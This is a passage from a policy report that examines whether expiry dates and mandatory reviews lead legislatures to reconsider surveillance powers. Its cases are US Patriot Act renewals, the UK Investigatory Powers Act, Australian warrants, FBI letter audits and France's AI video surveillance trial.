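The other renewals that brought changes also followed disclosures. The report about warrantless spying came out during the 2005 debate, the NSA's breaches came to light in 2017, and the FBI's misuse of Section 702 was public well before April 2024. The 2020 lapse came three months after the Justice Department's inspector general had found serious errors in the FBI's applications to monitor a former Trump campaign adviser. This supports Lauenroth's concession about what starts these debates. The 2014 and 2015 votes fit his claim that an approaching deadline makes people take the debates more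 seriously.

### Britain's temporary powers

Britain tried much more frequent deadlines. On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. Police could hold a terrorism suspect for up to seven days, the last five with approval from a minister rather than a judge. Ministers could also issue exclusion orders banning people from entering or living in Great Britain, which they used mostly against people with links to Northern Ireland.

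The 1974 Act would have ended after six months without a vote to continue it. Parliament replaced it in 1976, 1984 and 1989, moving to yearly renewal, and never refused to renew it. The 1984 version was due to end after five years regardless of the yearly votes, but the 1989 version dropped that limit. Some version of the Act stayed in force until the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it with permanent powers that covered all kinds of terrorism.

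Official reviewers examined the powers repeatedly, so a lack of information does not explain this. Lord Jellicoe's 1983 review suggested removing the words "Temporary Provisions" from the Act's title because they were no longer believable, but the government kept them. In 1987 Lord Colville recommended that ministers give up exclusion orders, but they kept these as well. The next year the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the police had held four suspects too long without bringing them before a judge. Ministers formally opted out of that part of the human rights convention and kept the seven-day detention limit.

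Reconsideration was harder in Parliament because members could accept or reject the order ministers laid before them but not amend it. An MP who disliked exclusion orders but wanted the police to keep their arrest powers could not vote to drop one and keep the other. Members of Congress can attach conditions to a renewal, and every significant change in the two American tables was made that way.

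Party politics mattered more than the deadlines. Labour had passed the 1974 Act, but in opposition it voted against renewal in most years after 1983. After winning power in 1997, it let exclusion orders lapse at the 1998 renewal, then made most of the other powers permanent in the Terrorism Act 2000. That Act improved on the temporary law by giving judges the decision on longer detention. IRA violence continued for most of this period, so supporters of renewal could reasonably say that the emergency had not ended.

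### Australia's online warrants

According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers, Australia's parliament similarly kept extending ASIO's questioning powers, most recently at the request of Anthony Albanese's government, though Albanese had called them "draconian" in opposition.

A newer law gives a cleaner test because it reached its first expiry date in 2026. In August 2021 Parliament gave the federal police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission three new kinds of warrant for fighting crime online. Data disruption warrants let officers alter or delete data to frustrate an offence. Network activity warrants let them enter the devices of a suspected criminal network to gather intelligence, and account takeover warrants let them take control of someone's online account. The bill passed both houses within 24 hours after months of little activity (George Criminal Lawyers, *Federal government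 granted unprecedented access to your online accounts*, 2021). All three powers were to end on 4 September 2026.

The authorities rarely used the powers. Counts published by the Parliament of Australia (2026) add up to 25 new warrants and 23 extensions by the end of 2024, and the Commission had not sought any data disruption or account takeover warrants. Jake Blight, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, gave the government his review of the powers in July 2025, more than a year before the deadline. He found them effective and thought they were still needed in some form.

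The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor was much less satisfied with the safeguards than with the powers. Members of an administrative tribunal had issued every warrant he examined, using a process designed over a century ago for physical searches. *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose* called for retired judges to issue the warrants, with independent technical advice and a public interest monitor to represent people who do not know they are targets. He supported keeping the powers only with a new system like this.

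The government accepted the first half of this in its February 2026 response. The Department of Home Affairs stressed his finding of a strong case for keeping the powers. It agreed that the Commission should lose data disruption warrants, but only "noted" the proposed new warrant system and left it to a wider review of surveillance law, which had begun in 2020 and was meant to take two years.

Ministers put the extension into a bill that also dealt with drug offences, extradition and policing at Sydney's new airport. The opposition did not oppose it in the House, but in *Crimes and Other Legislation Amendment (2026 Omnibus No. 1) Bill 2026*, Leeser (2026) called the last-minute extension "an admission of failure" by a government that had not delivered wider reform. In *Crimes and Other Legislation (Omnibus No. 1) Bill 2026 (Cth)*, the Law Council of Australia raised concerns about renewing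 the powers before fixing how officials issue warrants.

The Senate finished the bill on 20 August under a time limit on debate, as OPAX's *Crimes and Other Legislation Amendment (Omnibus No. 1) Bill 2026* (2026) records. The extension took effect on 27 August, eight days before the deadline, and runs to 4 September 2029.

The extension removed one of the Commission's powers, but the Commission had never used it, and the system the Monitor had judged unfit stayed as it was. Parliament had a public report, a year's notice and a bill it could amend, so the problems that explain the American votes of 2011 do not explain this vote. The government had enough votes to extend the powers first and reform them later.

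### Berman's and Lauenroth's predictions

When Berman published her argument in 2013, the American record strongly supported it. Congress had passed clean extensions at seven of the eight deadlines up to then, and at the other it had made fourteen provisions permanent. At the seven deadlines after Berman wrote, Congress added safeguards three times, let the powers lapse for good once, and passed three clean extensions, none longer than four months. Lauenroth, writing in 2025, relied mainly on the Section 702 renewals of 2018 and 2024. Berman and Lauenroth each described the period they drew on fairly well, and the leaks of June 2013 separate the two periods.

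Berman's claim that expiry dates do not prompt meaningful reconsideration is too strong. The phone records programme ended when it did partly because a law was about to expire. But she is right that time and calm alone do not ensure reconsideration. Congress was much calmer in 2011 than in 2001, and it still renewed a programme that an appeals court later found unlawful.

Lauenroth's prediction holds best when outsiders already know how officials use a power. When officials declassified so much in 2023, the public already knew that Section 702 existed and that the FBI had misused it. In 2010 and 2011, the deadline led only to a paper that had to be read in a locked room.

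His argument also depends on a legislature that can defy the executive. In Britain and Australia the government normally controls the lower house, so it can usually win a renewal vote without conceding much. The powers there changed mainly when the government wanted them to.

The earlier formula for how long an excess lasts, *T*/*q* (the years between renewals divided by the chance that one corrects it), can be applied to two real cases. British exclusion orders came up for renewal about once a year, and ministers dropped them after about two dozen votes, so *q* is about one in 24 and the expected life of the power is about 24 years. The American phone records programme came up for a full decision twice, in 2011 and 2015, and Congress ended it the second time. With decisions roughly four and a half years apart and a *q* of one in two, the expected life is nine years.

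Two cases cannot establish a rate, and the powers were very different. But British ministers faced a vote roughly every year and still kept their power more than twice as long. More frequent votes are therefore a poor substitute for giving members the information and freedom they need to change the law when they vote.

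## Do mandatory reviews change the law?

Legislators often order a review of an expiring power so that members know more about it when they vote. Ministers need not follow the reviewer's advice, as the cases of Britain's exclusion orders and Australia's online warrants showed. But a review that the British Parliament ordered in July 2014 helped bring about a rewrite of much of the country's surveillance law.

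### The 2014 Act and its reviewer

In April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Data Retention Directive, which made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. Britain's retention rules depended on it. Ministers responded with an emergency bill, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which Parliament passed in four days. It let ministers go on requiring companies to keep the data, and confirmed that British warrants could apply to companies overseas. These provisions would expire on 31 December 2016.

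According to David Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a review was part of the political agreement that won cross-party support for the UK's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014*. The Act required the minister to appoint the serving Independent Reviewer to consider privacy safeguards, oversight and the case for a new law. If reasonably practicable, the reviewer had to finish before 1 May 2015, twenty months before the power expired. The Prime Minister had to lay the report before Parliament and disclose whether he had removed anything from it, but the Act did not oblige the government to reply.

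Nobody had a clear duty to check the retention power in the meantime. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2015) could find no law requiring any independent body to examine the notices ordering companies to keep data.

Anderson (2015) reports in *A Question of Trust* that he had the highest level of security clearance and that the agencies withheld nothing he asked to see. He recruited three lawyers, a former civil servant and a technical consultant, and received written submissions from 67 people and organisations. He also showed ministers parts of his draft and negotiated over sensitive passages, so that the Prime Minister would not need to cut anything. The government published the report without redactions in June 2015, including case studies of bulk collection that the agencies had never made public.

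Anderson made 124 recommendations. He wanted to keep most of the existing powers, but he thought amendments had made RIPA "incomprehensible to all but a tiny band of initiates". He proposed replacing the patchwork with a single law and having judges authorise every warrant.

On the day the Anderson Report was published, Downing Street hinted that the Prime Minister would probably reject the proposed change to warrants, according to the Benton Institute's *UK intelligence agencies should keep mass surveillance powers, report says*. But in *Home Secretary on publication of the Anderson Report*, May promised a draft bill that autumn and told the Commons that the existing law's expiry date meant a new one had to be in place by the end of 2016. Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016, about a month before the deadline.

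### What became law

The Act adopted many of Anderson's main proposals, though often in a weaker form.

| Recommendation in 2015 | Outcome in the 2016 Act |
|---|---|
| Write one new law from scratch | Largely. The Act replaced RIPA's rules on interception and communications data, and the secret section 94 directions |
| Have judges authorise every warrant | Partly. Ministers issue warrants, and a judge must approve them |
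| Replace three surveillance commissioners with one commission | Partly. One Investigatory Powers Commissioner, but no separate commission |
| Allow appeals from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Yes, on points of law |
| Let the Tribunal declare laws incompatible with human rights | No |
| Keep officials who approve requests for communications data independent of the investigation | Yes, with exceptions |
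| Let serious crime warrants last six months | Yes |
| Drop magistrates' approval of councils' requests for communications data | No, although an independent office later took over this role |
| Do not make companies keep data about other firms' services without a compelling case | Yes. The Act rules this out |

The change to warrants is the clearest example of a compromise. Anderson wanted judges to decide whether to issue them. Under his proposal, judges would have to defer to ministers only when a minister certified that a warrant served defence or foreign policy, and could then reject the certificate only on the limited grounds courts use to review official decisions. The Act applied this limited review to warrants generally, so a minister now decides first and a judge then checks the decision. This was still a new constraint, because ministers had previously been able to authorise the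 interception of someone's calls without a judge's approval. Judges began approving warrants in 2018, three years after Anderson's report.

The government also asked Anderson to review the case for the bulk powers in the bill, because critics in Parliament doubted it. He delivered his report on 7 August 2016, and the government published it unaltered, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. His only recommendation was a panel of technical experts to advise the new commissioner, and Parliament added the panel to the bill.

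The courts supplied some of the safeguards the review did not. Anderson had left questions of legality to them. Two MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged the 2014 Act, and in July 2015 the High Court ruled that its retention power was incompatible with EU law. In December 2016, ten days before the power expired, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not require companies to keep everyone's data indiscriminately. It also said a court or independent body should normally approve access.

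Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 without a general requirement for independent approval of requests for communications data. In April 2018 the High Court gave ministers about six months to correct this, and they created an independent office to approve most requests. Anderson, the reviewer, had wanted judges to decide only some of them, such as novel or contentious ones, so the courts required more than he had recommended.

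The review's influence is hard to separate from other pressures for a new law. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had also called for one, Snowden's leaks had made the existing law hard to defend, and the expiry date forced ministers to legislate. Ministers also wanted new powers because disagreements within the coalition had stopped their Communications Data Bill in 2012. But the review gave both sides a shared account of the facts, and May described it as a sound basis for cross-party work. It also made the government consider requiring judges' approval, which it seemed reluctant to accept.

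Reviews do not always lead to tighter rules. The government asked Anderson to look at the 2016 Act again, and his *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) examined the rules on bulk personal datasets, which hold information mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. In 2024 Parliament amended the Act, making it easier for agencies to use datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy.

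### Auditing the FBI's letters

When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's Inspector General, Glenn Fine, to audit the FBI's national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. The Patriot Act had removed the requirement that the records concern a suspected foreign agent, and let the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices sign the letters. One letter can contain many requests. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and more than 143,000 from 2003 to 2005.

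For *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* (Fine, 2007), Fine's staff examined 77 case files containing 293 letters in Chicago, New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco. They found 22 possible violations of the law or of official rules that the FBI had not reported. The whole FBI had identified only 26 in three years. In 60 per cent of the files, agents had broken the FBI's internal policies, for example by failing to record that a supervisor had reviewed a request.

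The auditors also found more than 700 "exigent letters", which FBI staff had sent to three telephone companies to get records without first issuing a proper letter. Staff typically claimed in these letters that the FBI had already requested subpoenas, which was untrue, and sometimes sent them when there was no emergency. The FBI's database was missing so many requests that the Justice Department's classified reports to Congress, though delivered on schedule, had significantly understated the total.

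Fine blamed the misuse of the letters on carelessness, confusion, and poor training and supervision. He did not find that agents had abused them deliberately, and he thought the FBI could have obtained most of the information legally.

Fine's sample was not random, because his staff chose the four offices from the eight that had made the most requests. The FBI therefore checked a random tenth of its relevant field investigations. *The FBI’s Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders* (Fine, 2008) reports that this larger check found possible violations in 9.43 per cent of letters, compared with 7.5 per cent (22 of 293) in Fine's sample. The check found at least 640 possible violations, which implies up to 6,400 across the FBI over four years. Agents had told headquarters about fewer than 2 per cent of the ones the check found.

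The FBI announced reforms in response to the first audit. Over the following year it banned exigent letters, made training compulsory, set up a compliance office and introduced a new computer system for issuing letters. By August 2014 the FBI and the Justice Department had fully carried out 31 of 41 recommendations, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The office's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security* (2014) found substantially better compliance and mostly credited the computer system, which limited agents' choices through menus, filled in some fields automatically and sent each letter to a lawyer and a supervisor.

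Some of the improvement may have come from the scrutiny itself. Agents reported 84 possible violations in 2006, while the first audit was under way, and Fine thought his review was a large part of the reason. Requests also fell sharply from 2007 to 2009. A few FBI staff said agents had turned to other methods because of the scrutiny, but requests later returned to their usual level.

The audits had much less effect on the statute. The 2014 review still recommended an amendment to define "toll billing records", a term that determines which phone records the FBI can demand. The power to issue the letters also had no expiry date. In 2011, partly because of the audits, the Cato Institute's *Leashing the Surveillance State* urged Congress to add one, but that May Congress extended the temporary powers without changing the law on the letters. Congress banned the use of the letters for bulk collection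 in 2015, after Snowden's leaks.

An auditor who checks whether officials follow the rules will not necessarily question a secret ruling on what the rules mean. Congress had told Fine to examine Section 215 as well, and he testified that his office had found no illegal use of it in 2006, the year the FISA court secretly approved the bulk phone records programme. Even if his staff knew about the programme, he could not have described it in public testimony.

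### Six years to answer a five-year review

Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 lets judges in civil cases consider secret evidence that the person suing the government cannot see. A barrister called a special advocate sees the evidence and represents that person in the closed hearing, but usually cannot discuss the case with them after seeing it.

Parliament added a requirement to review the law after its first five years. The Society of Conservative Lawyers thought the bill would have been even harder to pass without this promise. If so, a review clause can win votes for a contested law, as Berman says an expiry date does, and the government gives up less with a review because the power continues whatever the reviewer finds.

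The Justice and Security Act 2013 required a review of closed material procedure after five years, which ended in June 2018. The minister had to appoint "a person" to carry it out as soon as reasonably practicable, but the Act did not name anyone or set a deadline. In *Secret Justice*, McCullough (2020), a barrister who had worked as a special advocate since 2002, found no sign of an appointment in January 2020, so the delay had begun well before the pandemic. Ministers appointed Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, in February 2021. He finished in ten months, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*, but the government took another eleven months to publish his report.

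The government took even longer to reply. In October 2023 the UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) complained that it had still not responded, although Ouseley had marked some recommendations as urgent. The government responded on 29 May 2024, almost six years after the review fell due and a week after the Prime Minister called an election, which his party lost.

Ouseley notes in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) that his remit covered how the hearings worked, not whether Parliament should have allowed them. He concluded that the law was meeting its aims and that most of the fears raised in 2013 had not come true, which makes the delay less damaging than it might have been. He also made 20 recommendations, ten of them about court rules. In *Closed material procedure* (2024), the UK government agreed to put six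 of those ten to the committee that makes the rules and rejected the other four. It also agreed to build a searchable database of secret judgments so that advocates could find earlier rulings, and admitted that the difficulty of finding them was older than the 2013 Act.

### An evaluation overtaken by a court

The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required the European Commission, the EU executive that had proposed the law, to publish an evaluation by 15 September 2010 and consider whether the law needed changing. The Commission published the evaluation seven months late, in April 2011, and relied heavily on statistics from national governments that were incomplete and hard to compare. It concluded that the EU should keep requiring companies to retain data but improve the rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, replied that the evaluation had not shown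 that the measure was necessary.

The Commission had still not proposed a revised directive when the Court of Justice annulled the existing one in April 2014. The case came from courts in Ireland and Austria, where campaigners and citizens had challenged national retention rules. The judges objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime, and did not properly limit who could see the data. The Commission could have seen these faults from the text alone, though it would have needed better statistics to show that the directive's benefits justified such a wide reach.

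The evaluation did not protect the law from the Court, and it did not lead legislators to fix it first.

### Australia's many reviews

Reviewers have examined ASIO's questioning and detention powers more often than any other power in this section, but they had more influence before Parliament created the powers. When a parliamentary committee examined the original bill in 2002, it made 15 recommendations, and the government accepted ten in full. In 2005, after the powers had been in use for two years, the same committee made 19. The government accepted six in full and six in part, and rejected seven, according to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security. The share accepted in full fell from two-thirds to under a third, which fits the argument that legislators have most leverage before the first vote, although the two sets of recommendations were not equally demanding.

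No committee then reviewed the whole regime until 2018. In 2016 the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, by then Roger Gyles, observed that Bret Walker's 2012 proposal to end ASIO's detention power "has not been acted on". According to the page for *Certain Questioning and Detention Powers in Relation to Terrorism*, the government said it was considering Gyles's report carefully. In 2018 the parliamentary committee also called for an end to the power. The Australian Government (2019) accepted this proposal in principle, and Parliament removed the power in 2020.

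Reviews have also become a reason to extend the powers. The committee began another compulsory review in September 2023, but it lapsed in March 2025 when Parliament dissolved for an election. In September 2025 Parliament extended the powers for eighteen months, partly so that the committee could finish its work. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Powers to Be Made Permanent* quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, telling Parliament that seven reviews had been "causing the parliament to extend the sunset date five times". This was part of his case for making the powers permanent. In February 2026 the committee backed the bill and asked for four changes to strengthen safeguards.

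### What the effective reviews shared

The five cases differ in how legislators set up the review.

| Review | Reviewer fixed in law | Date for the report | Power had an expiry date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2014 Act | Yes | 1 May 2015 | Yes | New Act within two years |
| FBI letters | Yes | 2007 | No | Practice improved, statute changed little |
| UK closed hearings | No | No fixed date | No | Partial response after almost six years |
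| EU data retention | Yes | 15 Sept 2010 | No | No revision before the Court annulled the law |
| ASIO powers, 2005 | Yes | Before July 2006 | Yes | Ten-year renewal, 6 of 19 recommendations accepted in full |

Access to classified material made both of the effective reviews possible. Fine's staff found almost as many possible violations in 77 files as the FBI had reported nationally in three years, and they could find them only by opening the files. According to Blackbourn in *Accountability, Counter-Terrorism and Civil Liberties*, Anderson objected to the privacy board that Britain later abandoned partly because he feared that the agencies would share less with a larger group. But Australia's Monitors could also see secret material, and Parliament still took eight years to act on Walker's main proposal.

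Naming the reviewer in the law mostly prevents delay. Anderson and Fine already had offices and could start at once, while Ouseley's appointment took 32 months. The reviewer also has to be independent, which the Commission was not when it evaluated a law it had proposed. A fixed programme may be safer than one the reviewer chooses. After the Independent Reviewer gained control of most of his programme in 2015, Anderson planned to review restrictions on suspects who had not been convicted, but the government asked him to review bulk powers instead. Blackbourn found that nobody had reviewed those restrictions for three years, although Parliament had made them tougher.

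A report due well before an expiry date gives legislators both evidence and a reason to use it. The British review of 2014 and the Australian review of 2005 were both timed this way, and the Australian one finished eight months before the powers were due to end. Pairing a review with an expiry date helps but cannot guarantee results. The FBI improved even without an expiry date, because its director could change how agents worked without waiting for Congress. The audits achieved little where the fault lay in the statute itself, as with the phone records it left undefined.

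This evidence does not show that a duty to respond is essential, since the 2014 Act produced the biggest change without one. A duty with a time limit would probably have shortened the eighteen-month wait for an answer to Ouseley. It might also have helped Parliament's human rights committee, whose reports on terrorism powers under the coalition government appear to have received no reply, according to Blackbourn. But ministers can meet such a duty by rejecting recommendations, as the Australian government did with seven.

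Repeat reviews and the reviewer's remit seem to matter at least as much. Congress required a second audit from Fine, and his office checked again in 2014, so the FBI knew that someone would count its errors afterwards. Ouseley's review happened only once. The remit limits what a review can change. Parliament asked Anderson directly about the case for a new law, whereas Lord Carlile, an earlier Independent Reviewer, had treated the need for special terrorism laws as "not open to question".

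Governments were also readier to accept safeguards when they wanted something that only a new law could give them. In 2015 British ministers wanted companies to keep records of the websites and online services people used. Their failed 2012 bill would have helped them obtain these records. Including approval by judges made the wider 2015 bill easier to pass. In 2020 the Australian government gave up ASIO's detention power in the bill that widened ASIO's questioning power. In 2006 the government had mainly needed a later expiry date, so the committee had little to bargain with.

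## Government AI authorised on trial or ahead of its rules

France's trial of AI video surveillance had most of the features of the effective reviews, with an outside committee, access to police control rooms and a report due before the power expired. It also counted how often the new tool was right, which has been rare for surveillance powers. British police and American immigration officers, by contrast, began using facial recognition before the rules meant to govern it took effect.

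### What the French software looks for

The French Parliament passed the law of 19 May 2023 to prepare for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Article 10 let the police, the fire service, and the security staff of the national railway (SNCF) and the Paris transport operator (RATP) run AI software on live video from public cameras and drones. The permission was due to end on 31 March 2025.

The French railway SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the committee that evaluated the trial. This shortage of staff explains the appeal of algorithmic video analysis. Organisers also expected more than 13 million Olympic spectators at about fifty sites.

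The software does not identify anyone. It looks for eight kinds of event, which the government listed in a decree:

- a person or vehicle in a closed area
- a person or vehicle going against the normal flow of traffic
- too many people in one place
- a sudden crowd movement
- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a fire
- a person on the ground after a fall

When the software detects one of these, it alerts an operator, who checks the image and decides whether to send someone. Technicians must first calibrate each camera, for example by marking the part of the picture where an alert would make sense.

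Parliament allowed officials to use the software only to protect sports, leisure and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, and only at the venue, around it and on the transport serving it. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use. The software could not use biometric data or facial recognition, or link its results automatically to other databases. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person.

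The Constitutional Council, which checks new laws against the constitution, approved the article two days before the law took its final form. The text allowed a prefect to end an authorisation once the reasons for it no longer applied, but the Council ruled that the prefect must do so.

A safeguard that relies on a human operator depends on that operator's judgement. In June 2024 France's national human rights commission warned that operators could fall into automation bias, following the software's suggestions instead of checking them. Operators also had little to check an alert against, because the software did not show them why it had raised it.

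### Cities that had not waited

Before France's 2023 law, Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes had acquired AI video analysis systems for "safe city" projects, and both SNCF and RATP had run their own programmes. Manufacturers were selling the software although its legality was uncertain.

In July 2022 the data protection authority, the CNIL, concluded that only a specific law could allow police to use such cameras to spot suspicious behaviour in public. It did not want the decision to be made through a series of local initiatives. Campaigners also went to court, but judges mostly disposed of their cases without ruling on whether the systems were lawful. In December 2023, for example, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, rejected an emergency request against one group of communes because the matter was not urgent enough.

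Article 10 therefore restricted the technology as well as authorising it. After May 2023, police could legally use it to analyse live video for security only under the trial, so cities that had bought broader systems could not simply switch them on.

A safeguard can be weak when officials do not realise that it applies to them. Tools for searching recorded video came under existing controls on investigation software, but interior ministry services used one such program, Briefcam, for years before they recognised this in 2023. They therefore sent the CNIL some of the required compliance documents years late. In December 2024 the CNIL formally ordered the ministry and six communes to correct their failings. It had also learned of one investigation in which police had used the program's facial recognition function.

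### The committee's late start

Parliament wanted a "multidisciplinary and objective" evaluation, and the government created the evaluation committee by decree in October 2023. Thirteen seats went to independent members: four members of Parliament, experts on data protection, technology and civil liberties, and a mayor whose town had not joined the trial. Ten went to the services that used or oversaw the software, including the Paris police, SNCF and RATP.

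| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Law authorises the trial |
| 28 August 2023 | Decree sets out how services may use the software |
| 11 October 2023 | Decree creates the evaluation committee |
| 28 November 2023 | Government appoints the chair |
| 3 March 2024 | Paris police run the first test, at a Depeche Mode concert |
| 18 June 2024 | Interior minister appoints the members |
| 25 July 2024 | Committee settles its evaluation method |
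| 31 December 2024 | Report due |
| January 2025 | Committee completes its report |
| 31 March 2025 | Trial due to end |

The police used the software for 107 days before the committee formally had members. The actual gap in oversight was much smaller, because the future members started work in February 2024, before their appointments were official, and several watched the first test from police headquarters. It was one of the shortest gaps in the record so far.

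The committee's late start still had drawbacks, as officials had already written the technical requirements and chosen the suppliers. It settled its method the day before the opening ceremony, several months after testing had begun. During the Games, the Paris police failed to tell it in time about some sites where they were using the software, including the Palace of Versailles. Cooperation improved later.

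The report was also a few weeks late. The law required the government to deliver it to Parliament three months before the trial ended, but committee members were still visiting SNCF on 6 January. The delay was much shorter than the American privacy board's, which lasted four and a half years.

The Comité d'évaluation relied for its figures on the police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes, which supplied counts from their own tests. Members compared these with what they saw on visits. Most of the figures were unflattering, even though services hoping to keep a tool have a reason to present it well.

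### What the alerts were worth

The simplest measure of an alarm system is the share of its alerts that are right:

share right = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

On the railways, 660 of 893 intrusion alerts were correct, or about 74 per cent. For abandoned objects, 206 of 629 alerts were correct, or about 33 per cent, so an operator responding to one of these alerts would usually find no abandoned object.

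| Place | Alerts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SNCF, intrusion | 893 | 660 true, 233 false |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 629 | 206 true |
| RATP, Olympics | 1,569 | 14 passed to the command post |
| Cannes, film festival | 37,194 | 25,639 processed, none needed an officer |

On the Paris metro, RATP staff passed 14 of their 1,569 Olympic alerts to the command post, less than 1%. This share doesn't measure accuracy, because some of the other alerts may have been correct but trivial, such as someone briefly stepping into a closed corridor.

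At the Cannes film festival the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff processed 25,639 of them, none of which needed an officer, and left 11,555 unprocessed. They would have had to pick out any genuine emergency from tens of thousands of other alarms.

Rare events make this hard even for good software. Suppose cameras record 100,000 scenes in a day and ten of them contain an abandoned bag. The software finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in every thousand of the other scenes. That still produces about a hundred false alerts, so only about 8 per cent of all alerts are right. Stricter settings would cut the false alerts but miss more bags.

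The four results do not rank the services fairly, because the sites, cameras, events and settings differed. Cannes also used a system from the company Videtics, while the others used one from Wintics. It was sometimes hard to decide whether an alert was correct, for example when someone had put a bag down and was standing a few metres away.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of events the software missed. Counting them would have required someone to watch all the footage and note every bag, fire and fall, which the software was meant to make unnecessary. The figures therefore measure how often staff wasted time on false alerts, but not how much danger went unnoticed.

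### A limited but real use

The Comité d'évaluation rated the eight functions very differently:

| Function | Technical performance |
|---|---|
| Intrusion, wrong-way movement, crowd density | Generally satisfactory |
| Crowd movements | Still uncertain, needs improvement |
| Abandoned objects, firearms | Uneven |
| Fires, people on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

It concluded that the software had limited but real operational value. The software led to only a small number of interventions and was most useful for spotting intrusions and wrong-way movement. Staff generally trusted it and had high expectations of it.

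The Olympics were a poor time to test the software. Police, soldiers, private guards and volunteers were everywhere, so the cameras seldom found something that no person nearby had seen. Commanders who wanted to minimise risk also preferred extra officers to an untested program. The committee found the software more useful at ordinary concerts and matches than at the Olympics, which Parliament had cited to justify it. Its usefulness also depended on how much time technicians had to train each camera and on whether anyone was free to respond to an alert.

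The committee thought that neither the trial's design nor its conduct violated civil liberties, and that the services had broadly complied with the law. It also thought the information given to the public needed improving. Very few people had sent comments or complaints, but this is weak evidence that people did not mind, since many may not have known what the cameras were doing.

The committee did not recommend whether France should abandon the software, extend it or make it permanent, because that was a political choice outside its remit. This was proper for a body that included the services using the software, but it left supporters and opponents free to draw their own conclusions. Parliament had never specified a result that would count as failure, so Gersen's warning about renewal dates without an agreed measure of success applies. A minister could cite the report's evidence of real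 use and a critic its evidence of limited use, and both would be quoting it fairly.

### From 2025 to 2030

The committee was still collecting figures for its report when two senior officials endorsed the trial. In September 2024 Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, told members of Parliament that the results were positive and that he favoured continuing. In October Prime Minister Michel Barnier promised to extend the methods tried out at the Games.

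The government first tried to secure an extension to 2027 by adding it to a transport security bill, which Parliament passed in March 2025. France's constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link to the bill under debate. On 24 April the Constitutional Council found no such link, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that campaigns against the software, recounts in a later submission to the Council. The Council annulled the extension without ruling on whether it violated privacy.

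The trial had already expired on 31 March when the decision came, so the software no longer had a legal basis. The annulment removed one extension but did not prevent another in a more suitable bill, which the government soon had.

The government put the extension into the bill preparing for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. According to the Assemblée nationale's records, a supporter in its law committee argued that the first trial had been too short. The supporter said that lack of time had affected both the choice of system and its settings, and that France would repeat the mistake if it did not prepare earlier.

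The evaluation supports this argument well. Services had about four months for calibration before the Games, and because the law allowed the software only at events, technicians could not adjust it beforehand. Lawmakers can learn little from such a rushed test about how a mature system would work. Supporters could also point out that the limits on biometrics and automatic decisions had been respected.

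The proposed dates were harder to explain, because the extension ran only to 2027 and so, by the supporter's own account, did not cover the 2030 Games. The Assembly debated it in early 2026 as article 35. The day after the debate, the president of the CNIL appeared before the same committee. The Assemblée nationale records that the committee's chairman described the CNIL as the body that would accompany and supervise the extension. Parliament approved the extension, and the trial resumed on a new legal basis.

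In spring 2026 the government introduced a security bill known as Ripost, which dealt with fireworks fired at police, illegal raves, street racing and laughing gas, among much else. On 20 May the Sénat, the upper house, debated article 19 of the bill under a heading that covered both a further extension of the trial and its widening.

By then Nuñez was interior minister. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026) records that, in the final debate on 21 July, he called the software indispensable and asked for the trial to run longer and cover more. He also mentioned the 2027 world cycling championships and the 2030 Games while discussing private security guards. Another supporter, Laetitia Saint-Paul, said that the state could not do without technology when violent groups used it to organise.

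Critics objected to the repeated extensions as much as to the software. Paul Molac complained that yet another extension made the cameras a little more ordinary, although most of his group voted for the bill. Émeline K/Bidi said the Conseil d'État had warned about restrictions on liberty that governments first justify by urgency and then gradually make permanent without assessment or debate. The Assembly passed the bill by 351 votes to 179.

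The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August and struck down several provisions, RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported. One of its objections was that rules that would have let police officers conceal their names were too vague in scope, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026). The Council left the video trial in place. The government then published the law, as Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) notes.

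The final text, now article 50, changes three things, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026):

- The trial runs until 2030.
- Officials may use the software around buildings and other places open to the public that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. They no longer need an event.
- An authorisation can last three months, where it used to last a few weeks, and a prefect can renew it for as long as the threat lasts.

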